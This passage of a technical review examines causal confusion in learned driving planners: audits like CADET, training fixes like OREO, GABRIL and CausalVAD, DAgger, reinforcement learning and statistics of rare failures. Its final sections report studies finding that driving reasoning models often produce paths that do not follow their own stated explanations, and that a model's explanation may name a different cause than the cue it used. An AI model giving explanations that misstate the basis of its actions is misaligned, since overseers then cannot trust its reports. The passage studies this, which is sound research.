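Another approach is to look inside the planner and remove, one by one, the objects it has detected. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents an audit of this kind that needs no retraining. It looks for plans that depend on an object that shouldn't matter, which is the opposite of the error the Check-Up measures.

Many recent planners represent each detected object as a separate set of numbers, called a query. CADET deletes one query, runs the planning part of the network again and measures how far the plan moves. It divides this distance by the largest one that deleting any single object in the scene produces, which gives the object an influence Ĩ between 0 and 1.

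Influence alone can't tell a good reason from a bad one, since a planner should respond strongly to a car braking ahead. CADET therefore gives each object i a physical plausibility:

ρ_i = c_i × max(π_i, τ_i) × ω_i

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object exists, π is how far the object or its predicted path overlaps the space the car will drive through, and τ increases as the time to a possible collision gets shorter. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. CADET then calculates a score:

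score_i = Ĩ_i × (1 − ρ_i) × (1 + λσ_i)

The last factor, weighted by λ, raises the score of objects whose influence varies (σ) between environments such as sun and rain. CADET gives a score of zero to any object with a plausibility of 0.6 or more, so it never flags that object. It flags any other object that scores above 0.5 as a likely wrong cue.

Guo and colleagues first tested the audit on 400 artificial scenes, using a simple planner programmed to brake wrongly for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards only in sunshine. CADET found 89% of the objects on which the planner wrongly relied, and 95% of its flags were correct. Flagging objects by influence alone found 92% of them, but only 34% of those flags were correct. This test shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The planner was also programmed to brake for objects on a collision course, and CADET defines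 a legitimate cause using much the same geometry, so the two were likely to agree.

They then audited SparseDrive, a planner trained on real recordings, using 81 frames and 4,016 detected objects from nuScenes. On average, removing a physically plausible object moved the plan 9.5 times as much as removing an implausible one. This is good evidence that SparseDrive's planning responds mainly to relevant road users, at least among those it has detected.

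Guo and colleagues also report that spurious reliance was "occasionally severe", because the most influential implausible object in each frame moved the plan by 0.048 on their relative scale, about as much as the average plausible object (0.046). This compares the maximum of one group with the average of the other, which may make the problem look worse than it is. Each frame had about 50 objects, most of them implausible, and the largest of dozens of values will usually be well above their average.

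The scoring formula has a related weakness. Because CADET divides each object's influence by the largest in the frame, one object always has an influence of 1, even if the planner barely responds to anything. If that object has a plausibility below 0.5, its score exceeds 0.5 and CADET flags it, so a frame with nobody near the car's path will almost always produce a warning.

### Whether geometry can define a cause

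Recordings alone may not be enough to tell a wrong cue from a real cause, so the physics-based criterion uses the layout of the road as independent evidence. A mailbox beside the road cannot collide with the car, however often drivers braked near one.

But a good driver also responds to things that are not yet on a collision course. A child standing still at the kerb, 4 metres to the side of the car's path, has no predicted path that crosses the car's and no time to collision, so π and τ are both zero. The plausibility is then zero too, and the extra weight for pedestrians doesn't change that because it is a multiplier. If the planner slowed down for the child, CADET could flag the child as a wrong cue. Guo and colleagues acknowledge a similar error in their artificial scenes, where the audit sometimes flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to move into the lane.

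The criterion also depends on the planner's own detector. If the detector is 30% confident about a pedestrian directly in the car's path, and the pedestrian has a weight of 1, the plausibility is at most 0.3. A planner that responded strongly to the pedestrian could get a score of 0.7, and CADET would recommend ignoring the pedestrian. A pedestrian the detector missed doesn't appear in the audit.

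Conversely, an object can be physically relevant without being the reason the expert acted. The car ahead at a traffic light is always a plausible cause, so CADET would not flag a planner that ignored the light and set off whenever that car did. The nuScenes audit removed only detected road users and objects, so it did not test reliance on the self-driving car's own speed, crossing markings or the route, which are among the main cues in the other published cases.

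CADET can also delete the flagged objects while the planner is running and compute a new plan. On SparseDrive, this raised the average path error from 0.89 to 0.96 metres and the collision rate from zero to 0.08%. Guo and colleagues take the small change as proof that path error cannot detect causal reliance, but it is equally consistent with some of the deleted objects having been useful. Their stability measure improved only from 0.887 to 0.896, and they note that it overstates the benefit on real frames, where nobody has labelled the irrelevant objects. They leave to future work closed-loop driving, where deleting the wrong object could cause a collision.

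## Training methods meant to remove the wrong cue

Deleting a suspicious object from the policy's input while the car is driving doesn't change the policy itself, so the same fault can return at the next junction. Most researchers have instead tried to change the training. Some train the policy to rely on particular parts of its input. Others let it drive or query an expert during training, so that a wrong cue causes failures that training can correct.

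Better driving after such training doesn't prove that a wrong cue caused the earlier errors. The training may also reduce overfitting, supply extra labels or give the policy practice at recovering from errors, and any of these could raise its driving score. Researchers have stronger evidence if they change the suspected cue and find that the retrained policy reacts to it less than the old one did, while still reacting to the real hazard. Few of the studies below include such a test.

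### Hiding whole objects

OREO, the method in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, hides random objects from the policy during training. A separate network first learns to represent each patch of an image with one of 512 codes and to rebuild the image from those codes. Patches that look alike tend to get the same code, so the paddles in Pong may share one code and the background another. While the policy trains, OREO selects each code with a probability of one half and blanks out every patch that has a selected code.

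Ordinary dropout hides individual units of the network independently. If a brake lamp on the dashboard affects ten units and dropout hides each one half the time, it hides all ten in only about one example in a thousand, so the policy can nearly always use the lamp. OREO hides all units with the same code at once. If the ten units share a code, OREO hides the lamp in half of the examples, and the policy then has to predict the braking from something else.

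The researchers tested OREO on 27 Atari games with the expert's previous action displayed on the screen. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, OREO averaged 105.6, compared with 73.2 for plain cloning and 79.0 for ordinary dropout. They also trained policies on 150 demonstrations from CARLA and measured how often each policy completed its route in closed loop.

| Task | Plain cloning | Ordinary dropout | OREO |
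|---|---|---|---|
| Driving straight | 75.0% | 82.0% | 87.0% |
| One turn | 43.0% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Full route | 16.9% | 30.4% | 35.7% |
| Full route with moving obstacles | 18.0% | 26.0% | 30.0% |

Ordinary dropout accounts for more than half of the gain in every row, although it does not target objects. With so few demonstrations, much of the improvement may come from less overfitting. The researchers did not identify a wrong cue that the cloned CARLA policy was using, and they acknowledge that OREO does not identify what caused the expert's actions. It is as likely to hide a pedestrian as a lamp. The lamp is visible again when the policy drives, so the policy may still use it.

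### Training on where drivers look

Human gaze offers a way to choose which parts of the image matter. Biswas and colleagues used it to decide which regions to blur. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, compare the policy's attention with the driver's directly. Their software draws a soft-edged spot where the driver was looking, and adds fainter spots for the frames just before and after. It also makes a map of where the network's last image-processing layer responds most strongly. Training then minimises

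L = L_cloning + λ × average of (response map − gaze map)²

where λ sets how much the gaze counts. The policy doesn't need gaze data when it drives.

The mathematical case for GABRIL assumes that gaze does not depend on misleading cues:

P(g | do(s, t)) = P(g | do(s, t′))

Here g is the gaze, s is the real causes of the driver's action, and t and t′ are two settings of everything else. The assumption is plausible for a brake lamp, which drivers seldom look at, but less so for a painted crossing, because a careful driver looks at the crossing whether or not anyone is there. Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes fails. Their proof also requires that the gaze map alone be enough to reconstruct the policy's internal features. They drop this condition in practice because a policy needs to know more than where to look.

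GABRIL's developers tested it in CARLA on ten Bench2Drive tasks that they considered especially likely to cause causal confusion. They recorded 20 human demonstrations of each task, 71 minutes of driving in all. Compared with cloning on the same recordings, GABRIL raised the closed-loop driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and by 8.5% in new combinations of weather and lighting. They trained only one model per method, so chance may account for part of the difference. The 76% figure in the paper's abstract is how much larger GABRIL's gain was than that of the next best method, Biswas and colleagues' blurring, which implies that blurring improved the score by just under 5%.

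The video-game results are more informative about cues. Across 15 Atari games, GABRIL beat cloning by an average of 13.0% on the normal screen and 27.1% when the screen also displayed the previous action, a known wrong cue. The larger gain is fairly direct evidence that training on gaze reduces a policy's reliance on such cues. The researchers did not run a similar comparison in CARLA. They also say that GABRIL is not designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information is spread over time rather than located somewhere in the image.

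### Replacing parts of the expert's path

*Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* attributes causal confusion mainly to the training labels. An expert's recorded path contains small deviations due to driving style, weather or imprecise steering. The researchers argue that these deviations act as noise and make it harder for a policy to learn which parts of the scene should determine its actions. They therefore replace part of the expert's path with targets from the planner's own perception module.

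The method adds three losses. A lane-choice loss trains the planner to pick the left, current or right lane, using the end of the expert's path to determine the correct lane. A lane-centre loss moves each point of the expert's path to the centre of the detected lane if the two are close enough. A collision loss penalises plans that overlap the predicted position of another road user.

The table shows success rates on closed-loop merging and overtaking tasks in Bench2Drive as the researchers added these losses to a planner trained by imitation.

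| Training | Open-loop path error | Closed-loop success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.87 m | 14.89% |
| Plus lane centres | 0.78 m | 25.35% |
| Plus lane choice | 0.75 m | 34.10% |
| Plus collision penalty | 0.77 m | 54.17% |
| New losses without imitation | 2.89 m | 33.40% |

On the whole benchmark, the full method had a driving score of 78.08 and a success rate of 48.64%, compared with 42.35 and 15.00% for VAD, the planner on which the researchers modelled their own. A planner trained without the imitation loss had more than three times the path error of the imitation-only planner but succeeded more than twice as often.

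These gains are large, but they do not show that the original planner relied on a wrong cue. The new losses directly train the planner to stay in its lane and avoid collisions, which would help a planner with almost any fault. The collision penalty produced the largest single increase, about 20 percentage points. The method also includes extra perception training on lane centres and traffic lights, and the paper does not make clear whether the imitation-only planner received it.

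Noisy labels are also a different problem from causal confusion as de Haan and colleagues defined it. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats imperfect demonstrations as one source of ordinary covariate shift, since a policy that copies them perfectly also copies their flaws. To show that cleaner labels stopped a planner from relying on a wrong cue, the researchers would have had to alter the cue in a scene and compare the two planners' responses.

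### The backdoor adjustment in CausalVAD

In *CausalVAD* (2026), Tang, Zhou and colleagues build an approximation of a formula from causal statistics into VAD. Tang also led the AdaptiveAD study described earlier. In one of their examples, vehicles in the recordings brake mostly at junctions, so a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one, and react slowly when a vehicle brakes somewhere else.

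The junction is a confounder, because it influences both what the planner detects and what the expert does. The formula, known as the backdoor adjustment, removes its influence:

P(Y | do(S = s)) = Σ_z P(Y | S = s, Z = z) P(Z = z)

Y is the driving decision, S is a feature of the scene (such as whether a vehicle ahead is braking), and Z is the context (such as a junction or an open road). Ordinary training and the adjustment both average over contexts, but ordinary training weights each context by P(Z = z | S = s), how often it occurs with that feature, while the adjustment weights it by how often it occurs overall.

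To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a dataset has 200 moments at junctions and 800 on open road. At junctions, a vehicle ahead brakes in 100 moments, and the expert slows in 90 of those. On open road, a vehicle ahead brakes in 40 moments, and the expert slows in 24 of those.

- Without the adjustment, the expert slows in 114 of the 140 moments with a braking vehicle, or 81%.
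- With the adjustment, the figure is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

The unadjusted figure is higher because experts also slow at junctions for other reasons, and most of the braking vehicles were at junctions.

The adjustment is valid only if the contexts in Z account for every common cause of the scene feature and the expert's decision, Z is not itself a result of the feature, and every combination of feature and context occurs in the recordings. The first condition would fail if the expert could see a pedestrian that the sensors missed, because no context computed from the sensors would include the pedestrian. The third would fail if no vehicle in the recordings had braked on open road, and the 60% could not then be estimated.

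Even a valid adjustment does not directly give the best action, because the 66% is an average over all roads. The relevant figure is 90% at a junction and 60% on open road. A planner should use the context when it is a good reason to drive differently.

### What the dictionary stands for

nuScenes has no labels for driving context, so Tang and colleagues build a substitute for them. They run an already trained VAD over the training set and collect its internal representations of objects, map elements and the motion of other road users. They then use an algorithm to group similar representations and store the average of each group as an entry in a dictionary. The dictionary has 19 entries (ten for objects, three for the map and six for motion), each meant to represent a typical driving context.

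The researchers then train a new planner with the dictionary fixed. Added modules use it to estimate how much of each representation comes from the context, and subtract that part:

cleaned representation = original − gate × estimated context

The gate is a set of learned values between 0 and 1 that control how much to remove. A similar subtraction corrects the scores that the planner uses to classify objects.

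It is doubtful that the entries represent contexts. The researchers chose ten object entries because nuScenes has ten object categories, so one group may just be pedestrians, who are a real reason to brake. The dictionary also has no entry for the car's own speed, a well-documented shortcut. The subtraction also relies on the assumption that the causal and contextual parts of a representation simply add together. Tang and colleagues describe their method as an approximation and do not claim to prove that it identifies causal effects.

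The training loss is the same as VAD's, so the modules still learn whatever subtraction best fits the recordings, and a misleading cue that predicts the expert's actions well could remain. The researchers varied the dictionary's size and the grouping algorithm, but a dictionary of random vectors would have better tested whether its contents matter.

They compared CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, a small version of the original planner.

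| Measure | Kind of test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes path error | Open-loop | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| The same, turns only | Open-loop | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| nuScenes collision rate | Open-loop | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| NAVSIM score | Open-loop | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | Closed-loop | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | Closed-loop | 14.18% | 19.42% |

CausalVAD's most impressive result, a 75% reduction in collisions, comes only from an open-loop test. In closed-loop testing, it improved on VAD-tiny but still failed about four routes in five.

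### Tests with a false speed and added noise

The CausalVAD paper tests the effect of changing a suspected cue, which most studies of this kind do not do. When the researchers set the speed input to zero, the open-loop path error rose to 6.94 metres for VAD-tiny and 4.80 metres for CausalVAD. They take the smaller increase as a sign that CausalVAD depends less on speed. But CausalVAD also started with a smaller error, and the proportional increases were similar. Setting the speed to zero multiplied the error by 9.4 for VAD-tiny and 8.9 for CausalVAD, and halving it multiplied the error by 5.1 and 5.3, respectively.

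The closed-loop results are slightly more favourable. With a false speed of zero, CausalVAD kept 36% of its driving score and VAD-tiny kept 28%. The training may have slightly reduced the dependence on speed, but most of it remained. According to the supplement, VAD-tiny had no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with how much its score fell when it was given a false speed.

In another test, the researchers added noise to the planners' internal representations of other road users. The strongest noise raised the collision rate from 0.44% to 1.87% for VAD-tiny and from 0.11% to 0.38% for CausalVAD. Tang and colleagues regard this as proof that their method removes misleading links. However, other road users are often the real reason to brake, and the noise would also have little effect on a planner that made little use of them. Removing a pedestrian from the car's path, as in the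 Check-Up, would help distinguish a robust planner from one that largely ignores other road users.

### Choosing among possible causes by trial

In the methods above, researchers decide in advance what the policy should attend to. De Haan and colleagues instead train one network to drive with many sets of inputs, then find out which set works.

Suppose the observation X has n separate variables. A mask G contains a 1 for each variable the policy may use and a 0 for each variable it may not. The policy for that mask is

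π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

where ⊙ multiplies each variable by its entry in the mask, so that excluded variables become zero. The network f also receives the mask itself, which allows it to distinguish a hidden variable from one that really is zero. The masks change at random during training, and the network learns to imitate the expert as well as it can with whatever it has. In the brake-lamp example, the variables might be the pedestrian, the traffic light and the lamp. One of the eight possible masks hides only the lamp.

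Researchers can't choose the best mask from the recordings alone, because a policy that uses the lamp also predicts the expert's actions well. De Haan and colleagues propose two ways to do so.

- **By reward.** The software picks a mask, lets the policy complete a run and records the total reward. After each run, it fits a weight to every variable by linear regression and then favours masks that contain the variables with high weights. A policy that waits for the lamp before braking would do badly, so the lamp's weight would fall.
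- **By asking the expert.** The software lets the policy run with random masks and looks for the situations where different masks disagree most about what to do. It asks the expert about those situations and favours the masks that agree with the answers. For example, if there is a pedestrian ahead and the lamp is off, a policy that uses the lamp drives on, and one that uses the pedestrian brakes.

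The weights make the search manageable because 30 variables give more than a billion possible masks but only 30 weights and a constant to estimate. The method assumes that each variable contributes the same benefit whichever others the policy has, so a variable that helps only in combination with another may get the wrong weight.

### How well the search worked

De Haan and colleagues tested the search on the five control problems to which they had added the expert's previous action. In MountainCar and Hopper, choosing the mask by reward recovered most of the lost performance within tens of runs. They confirmed that the chosen mask kept the true causes and excluded the added cue. In Pong and UpNDown, the method performed as well as a policy that had never received the cue, and it improved results in Enduro.

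This result is the clearest confirmation that a wrong cue caused the problem. The demonstrations and the trained network stayed the same throughout the search, so the improvement came from the choice of inputs. But the researchers had added the cue themselves, and they did not test the solution on driving.

The method would be much harder to apply to traffic, because it needs each variable to represent something distinct. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, which already reduced performance. The researchers also mixed MountainCar's variables so that each number combined all of them. With mixing, the reward was −145 after 30 runs, compared with −137 without it, and −165 after 20 expert queries, compared with −140.

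Choosing by expert answers failed on the Atari games, which De Haan and colleagues think is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect substitute for earning a high reward. When the OREO researchers later applied the method to their 27 games without trial runs, it scored 71.7, slightly below plain cloning. They report that trial runs improved the results only slightly.

### Asking the expert about the policy's own situations

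DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, also consults the expert but uses the answers to retrain the policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in the paper that described how imitation errors compound. It repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data and train again.

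The brake-lamp example shows how this can remove a wrong cue that nobody has identified. In the original recording of a stop, the lamp was on in 29 of the 30 frames in which the expert braked. Suppose the policy approaches a pedestrian without braking, producing another 30 frames, all with the lamp off. The expert labels all of them "brake". The pedestrian is then present in all 60 braking frames, but the lamp is on in only 29, so it predicts braking poorly.

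De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of expert answers in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match the reward that their method reached with far fewer. Their method needs fewer because the answers only have to distinguish between policies that the network has already learned. But DAgger doesn't require the input to consist of separate, meaningful variables.

The labels are hard to collect from people because the expert has to choose steering and braking quickly without controlling the car. Spencer and colleagues consider this impractical in many settings. More labels also won't help if the expert knows something the policy can't detect, as in the earlier example of a driver who can see through fog.

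An improvement after DAgger is weak evidence of what was originally wrong with a policy. The new data breaks misleading correlations, but it also trains the policy to recover from unfamiliar positions, so a policy that used the right cues but steered badly would improve too.

### Whether the problem is causal at all

Spencer and colleagues argue that distribution shift, made worse by feedback from the policy's own mistakes, is enough to explain the failures that others attribute to causal confusion. They expect unlimited, varied data to solve the problem when nothing is hidden from the policy.

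Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three kinds. In an easy problem, the policy can reproduce the expert exactly, and engineers need only collect enough data. In a hard problem, it can't, and its mistakes lead to situations the expert never visits, so it needs further help from the expert. They suspect that many real problems lie between these two, in what they call the Goldilocks regime. There the policy can't reproduce the expert exactly, but the expert occasionally visits every situation the policy will reach.

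For this middle case, they derive a limit on how many more mistakes the policy makes than the expert:

extra mistakes ≤ min(TCε, T²ε)

T is the number of decisions, ε is the error rate, and C is the maximum ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does. The formula assumes that one wrong action leads to at most one extra mistake later. With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and C = 5, the limit is 0.5 mistakes, compared with 10 in the worst case. ALICE, a proposed family of methods, aims to reduce the limit to Tε, or 0.1. It runs the policy in a simulator to measure which situations it reaches, then adjusts the training on existing recordings to account for how those situations differ from the recorded ones, without needing new answers from the expert.

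The objection is strong for the copycat and inertia problems, where the policy's own actions create the misleading input. It is weaker for the construction sites in CARLA. PlanT 2.0 failed to react to a site without cones even in open-loop tests, where its earlier actions had no influence on the scene. The missing cones were a distribution shift that feedback did not cause. To predict that this shift would be harmful, an engineer had to know that the planner relied on cones.

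The best reply to Spencer and colleagues is that distribution shift and causal confusion are compatible explanations, because a wrong cue determines which shifts a policy can't handle. A policy that brakes for the pedestrian and one that relies on the lamp may have the same error on the recordings, but only the first will still brake when the lamp is broken.

The appeal to unlimited data is also weak in practice, because the mathematical guarantee requires data that covers every relevant situation, and ordinary recordings lack some of the most important ones. Careful drivers do not approach a pedestrian at full speed, so C is infinite for that situation, and reweighting the recordings cannot add it. By Spencer and colleagues' own classification, this is a hard problem. Bansal and colleagues found that plain cloning could not handle complex driving even with 30 million examples, but this does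 not settle the dispute, because a policy with the right cues might also fail in situations absent from its training.

Spencer and colleagues also object that de Haan and colleagues' method needs an expert available to query. This is true only when the expert is used to choose the mask. The mask can also be chosen by reward, which requires a reward signal and a setting where bad policies can be run safely.

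### Combining imitation with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that lead to high rewards more likely. Waymo researchers combined this with imitation in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). They trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of human urban driving, using simple rewards as well as the imitation loss, and grouped their test scenarios by how likely a collision was.

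Imitation alone did well in the easier scenarios, which the recordings covered well. In the most difficult group, adding reinforcement learning reduced failures by more than 38% relative to imitation alone. The result is more convincing because the policy learned from a large amount of real human driving rather than from a program in CARLA.

Reduced reliance on a wrong cue is only one possible reason for the improvement. Reinforcement learning also gives a policy practice at correcting its own errors and changes the penalty for each mistake. In the earlier calculation with an imperfect detector, a large penalty for hitting someone would make the quiet-road policy brake at a detection, even with the same detector and recordings. To separate these explanations, the researchers would need to change individual cues in the hardest scenarios and compare the policies before and after the additional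 training.

RAD, a system from 2025, applies reinforcement learning in scenes built with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a real place as many small, translucent blobs that a computer can render from new viewpoints. The car can therefore leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images. According to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, RAD uses specialised rewards to help the policy learn real-world causal relationships. Realistic images should make a policy less likely to depend on a simulator's simplified graphics, but a realistic copy of a street also preserves the street's correlations unless the engineers change what happens there.

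### Cues that the simulator never puts to the test

Reinforcement learning can correct a wrong cue only if relying on it lowers the reward. If every construction site in a simulator has cones, and cones never appear anywhere else, a policy that steers around cones will take the same actions and earn the same rewards as one that steers around obstructions. Training longer won't help, because the rewards don't distinguish between the two policies.

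A few exceptions can be enough to train out the wrong cue if the penalty is large. Suppose that passing a site safely earns 1 point, a collision loses 100, and one site in 1,000 has no cones. A policy that relies on cones averages 0.899 points per site, while one that responds to the obstruction averages 1. Under a cloning loss that counted each site once, the two would differ by only 0.1%. Rewards can therefore give rare failures much more influence on training, if the simulator includes them.

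A policy's reliance on its own past motion is easier to test than its reliance on cones. In any closed-loop simulator, the car's speed and recent path depend on the policy's decisions from the start, so a car that repeats its last action will soon hit something or fail to restart after stopping. Reinforcement learning should therefore be better suited to the copycat and inertia problems than to cues in the scenery, which someone has to think to vary.

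The reward also has to discourage unnecessary stops. If it penalises only collisions, a car can stop at every empty crossing or stay stopped at green lights without penalty. Adding a reward for progress would discourage both, but setting it too high could encourage the car to take risks near pedestrians.

A simulator can also teach new shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 learned to recognise CARLA's arrangement of parked cars, and a policy trained by reward could do the same if that arrangement always preceded a hazard. In replayed traffic, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a policy could learn that other drivers never brake to let it in. Engineers can make the simulated drivers react, but the policy may then depend on how those particular drivers behave.

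## Rare situations and the record on public roads

A shortcut causes mistakes mostly in situations where the usual correlation breaks. These situations tend to be rare in the recordings, because a cue that often failed there would not have lowered the training error. The policy therefore has few examples of them to learn from, and it tends to fall back on common behaviour such as following the lane.

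### How little a rare situation adds to the average

Suppose a situation appears in 1 of every 100,000 recorded frames. If each occurrence lasts three seconds and the camera records ten frames a second, the situation comes up about once every 83 hours of driving.

Planner A in the earlier scoring example had an error of 0.5 metres in ordinary moments and 13.5 metres when it failed to brake. If it fails only in this situation, the failures raise its average error by 13/100,000 of a metre, or 0.13 millimetres. Making the ordinary predictions 0.03% more accurate would lower the average by slightly more than that. Squaring the errors gives large mistakes more weight, but the failures still add only about 0.7% to the loss.

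A large enough network could eventually learn both the rule and the exception, because mistakes on the exception still add a small penalty. But engineers usually stop training when the average penalty is barely falling, and by then the exception has had little influence. If each training step uses 1,000 randomly chosen frames, about 99 steps in 100 contain no example of it.

### More driving or different driving

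More data helps most if it separates the cue from the cause. In the invented example below, the policy can use the rule "stop at crossings, and nowhere else", which fails at empty crossings and when a pedestrian steps out elsewhere.

| Recordings | Occupied crossings | Empty crossings | Pedestrians elsewhere | Share of cases the rule gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 990 | 50 | 10 | 5.7% |
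| Ten times as much ordinary driving | 9,900 | 500 | 100 | 5.7% |
| Original plus 1,000 chosen cases | 990 | 550 | 510 | 52% |

Adding 9,450 cases of ordinary driving leaves the rule as accurate as before, whereas the 1,000 chosen cases make it useless. The larger ordinary set gives the network ten times as many exceptions to learn from, but their share of the data is unchanged, so it doesn't push the network towards learning them.

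Changing the proportions can make a policy less safe if its detector is unreliable. With the imperfect detector from the first section, a policy trained on the original mix would stop at every crossing, because 95% of them are occupied. The chosen cases lower that share to 64%, which is low enough for the policy to follow the detector instead. On the original road, it would drive on whenever the detector missed a pedestrian, which happens 15% of the time. Breaking the correlation is therefore safest when the policy can detect the real cause reliably.

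*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, illustrates how quickly ordinary data can stop helping. The researchers trained a small driving model on different amounts of video and measured its open-loop path error, which was 0.880 metres with 500,000 video segments and 0.874 metres with two million. Four times as much data therefore reduced the error by 0.7%. They kept the number of training steps the same, which may have limited the benefit of the larger set. It is also unclear from the average whether rare situations improved more than common ones. Extra recordings can even make driving worse, as with Codevilla and colleagues' stuck cars.

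NVIDIA's researchers also built a more selective set of 700,000 segments, each with a clear driving decision. In one category, people seem about to cross but the car rightly keeps going, because it has the right of way or they are waiting for it to pass. These examples show that a pedestrian's presence doesn't always mean the car should brake, although the paper doesn't measure what this category contributed.

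### What 300 passes can prove

If a policy fails in a fraction p of situations, its chance of passing n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A policy that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. So if a policy passes all 300, its failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For a large number of tests n, this upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

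| Tests passed, with no failures | Highest failure rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 75 | 3.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Waymo's removal test for ChauffeurNet used 20 scenarios with stop signs, so a perfect result was still consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate would take about 300 tests with no failures, or 473 tests in total if one failed.

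The calculation applies only to situations like those tested. If all 300 tests involve pedestrians on painted crossings, a policy that stops at every crossing will pass them all. These tests don't measure how often it stops at empty crossings or hits people elsewhere, and each of those rates requires a separate 300 tests. Running one scene 300 times with small variations gives a limit only for that scene.

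A counterfactual test answers a narrower question than a crash-rate estimate does, and it needs fewer scenes. If engineers remove the traffic cones from several scenes and the planner then ignores the obstacle in them, they know that it relies on cones. They still need a large sample to estimate how often this would cause a crash.

### Alpamayo-R1 and rare situations

Some researchers hope that models that reason can handle rare situations despite the shortage of examples. A vision-language-action model starts from a model trained on images and text, then learns to plan a path. Alpamayo-R1 first writes a short explanation, such as "nudge right to avoid construction barriers", and then generates a path. In principle, such a model could work out how to respond to a hazard that was not in its training data.

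Training labels that explain a driver's decisions have to give the right reasons. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, annotators of earlier datasets could watch the whole clip, so their explanations sometimes cited events that hadn't happened yet when the driver decided. NVIDIA's annotators first picked out possible causes from two seconds of video, and only then watched the next six seconds to name the driver's decision. They also had to prefer the immediate cause. When a car waits behind another at a red light, for example, the immediate cause is the stopped car ahead.

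The researchers fine-tuned the same small model in three ways to test whether the explanations helped. The table shows each version's open-loop error over six seconds, in metres.

| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary scenes | Challenging scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 0.834 | 0.994 |
| Path and names of manoeuvres | 0.821 | 0.928 |
| Path and explanations | 0.794 | 0.868 |

Explanations reduced the error by about 5% in ordinary scenes and by nearly 13% in challenging ones, which supports the claim that reasoning helps most in difficult situations. But about half the gain in the challenging scenes came from naming the manoeuvre without giving a reason for it. The error measure also favours the model, because the researchers let it propose six paths and counted only the one closest to the human driver's.

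The closed-loop evidence is weaker. It comes from 75 simulated scenarios of 20 seconds each, in which the other road users only replayed their recorded movements. The model with explanations left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the path-only model. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper's abstract describes as a 25% reduction. That difference is less than one scenario out of 75 and smaller than the reported uncertainties (±3 and ±2 percentage points). A version of the driving score that left out rear-end encounters barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.87.

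NVIDIA also drove a test vehicle through city streets without human intervention, but the paper gives no distance or number of trips. With so few details, the drive shows that the model can run in a car but provides little evidence of how it handles rare situations.

### Whether the explanation affects the path

In another NVIDIA experiment, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the explanations raised their average grade from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the planned path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85. Even full agreement wouldn't show which cue the model used, because it could brake for a painted crossing and then write that it was braking for a pedestrian.

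Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested newer models on unusual scenes. They recorded 1,000 scenarios over two years, including road closures, accidents and bad weather. Their planning score allows for several reasonable manoeuvres, and higher is better. The last column gives the share of scenarios in which the path matched every action the model had stated.

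| Model | Writes explanations | Planning score | Path error | Followed its explanation fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 3.29 | 10.90 m | – |
| DMAD | No | 3.52 | 10.04 m | – |
| AutoVLA | Yes | 3.13 | 22.12 m | 28.6% |
| OneVL | Yes | 3.91 | 3.70 m | 39.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Yes | 4.69 | 3.30 m | 15.9% |
| Alpamayo 2 | Yes | 5.06 | 2.51 m | 14.0% |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Three of the four reasoning models did, but the fourth, AutoVLA, scored below both models without explanations. The models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Even the better scores were modest, since most fell in a range that the researchers associate with ignoring an instruction or driving at the wrong speed.

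The two Alpamayo models produced the best plans, but those plans followed the models' own explanations the least. When the explanation and the path disagreed, the explanation was usually better, and the researchers could often improve the plan by converting the stated actions directly into movement. The models evidently had useful information about these scenes that their paths did not reflect.

Editing the explanation tests its influence more directly. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues kept the camera images the same and changed the stated decision, for example from nudging left to nudging right. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase to allow for sensitivity to wording. Changing the decision moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres, compared with 3.28 metres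 for blanking the cameras. Deleting the explanation moved the path by less than a centimetre.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link. It found that giving Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations, including emergency braking and strong acceleration, had no measurable effect on the path. The two studies differ on whether the text has a small influence or none, but both found that other inputs matter far more. *CausalDriveBench* identifies these as the camera images and the car's own past motion, and past motion is the input that makes copying possible.

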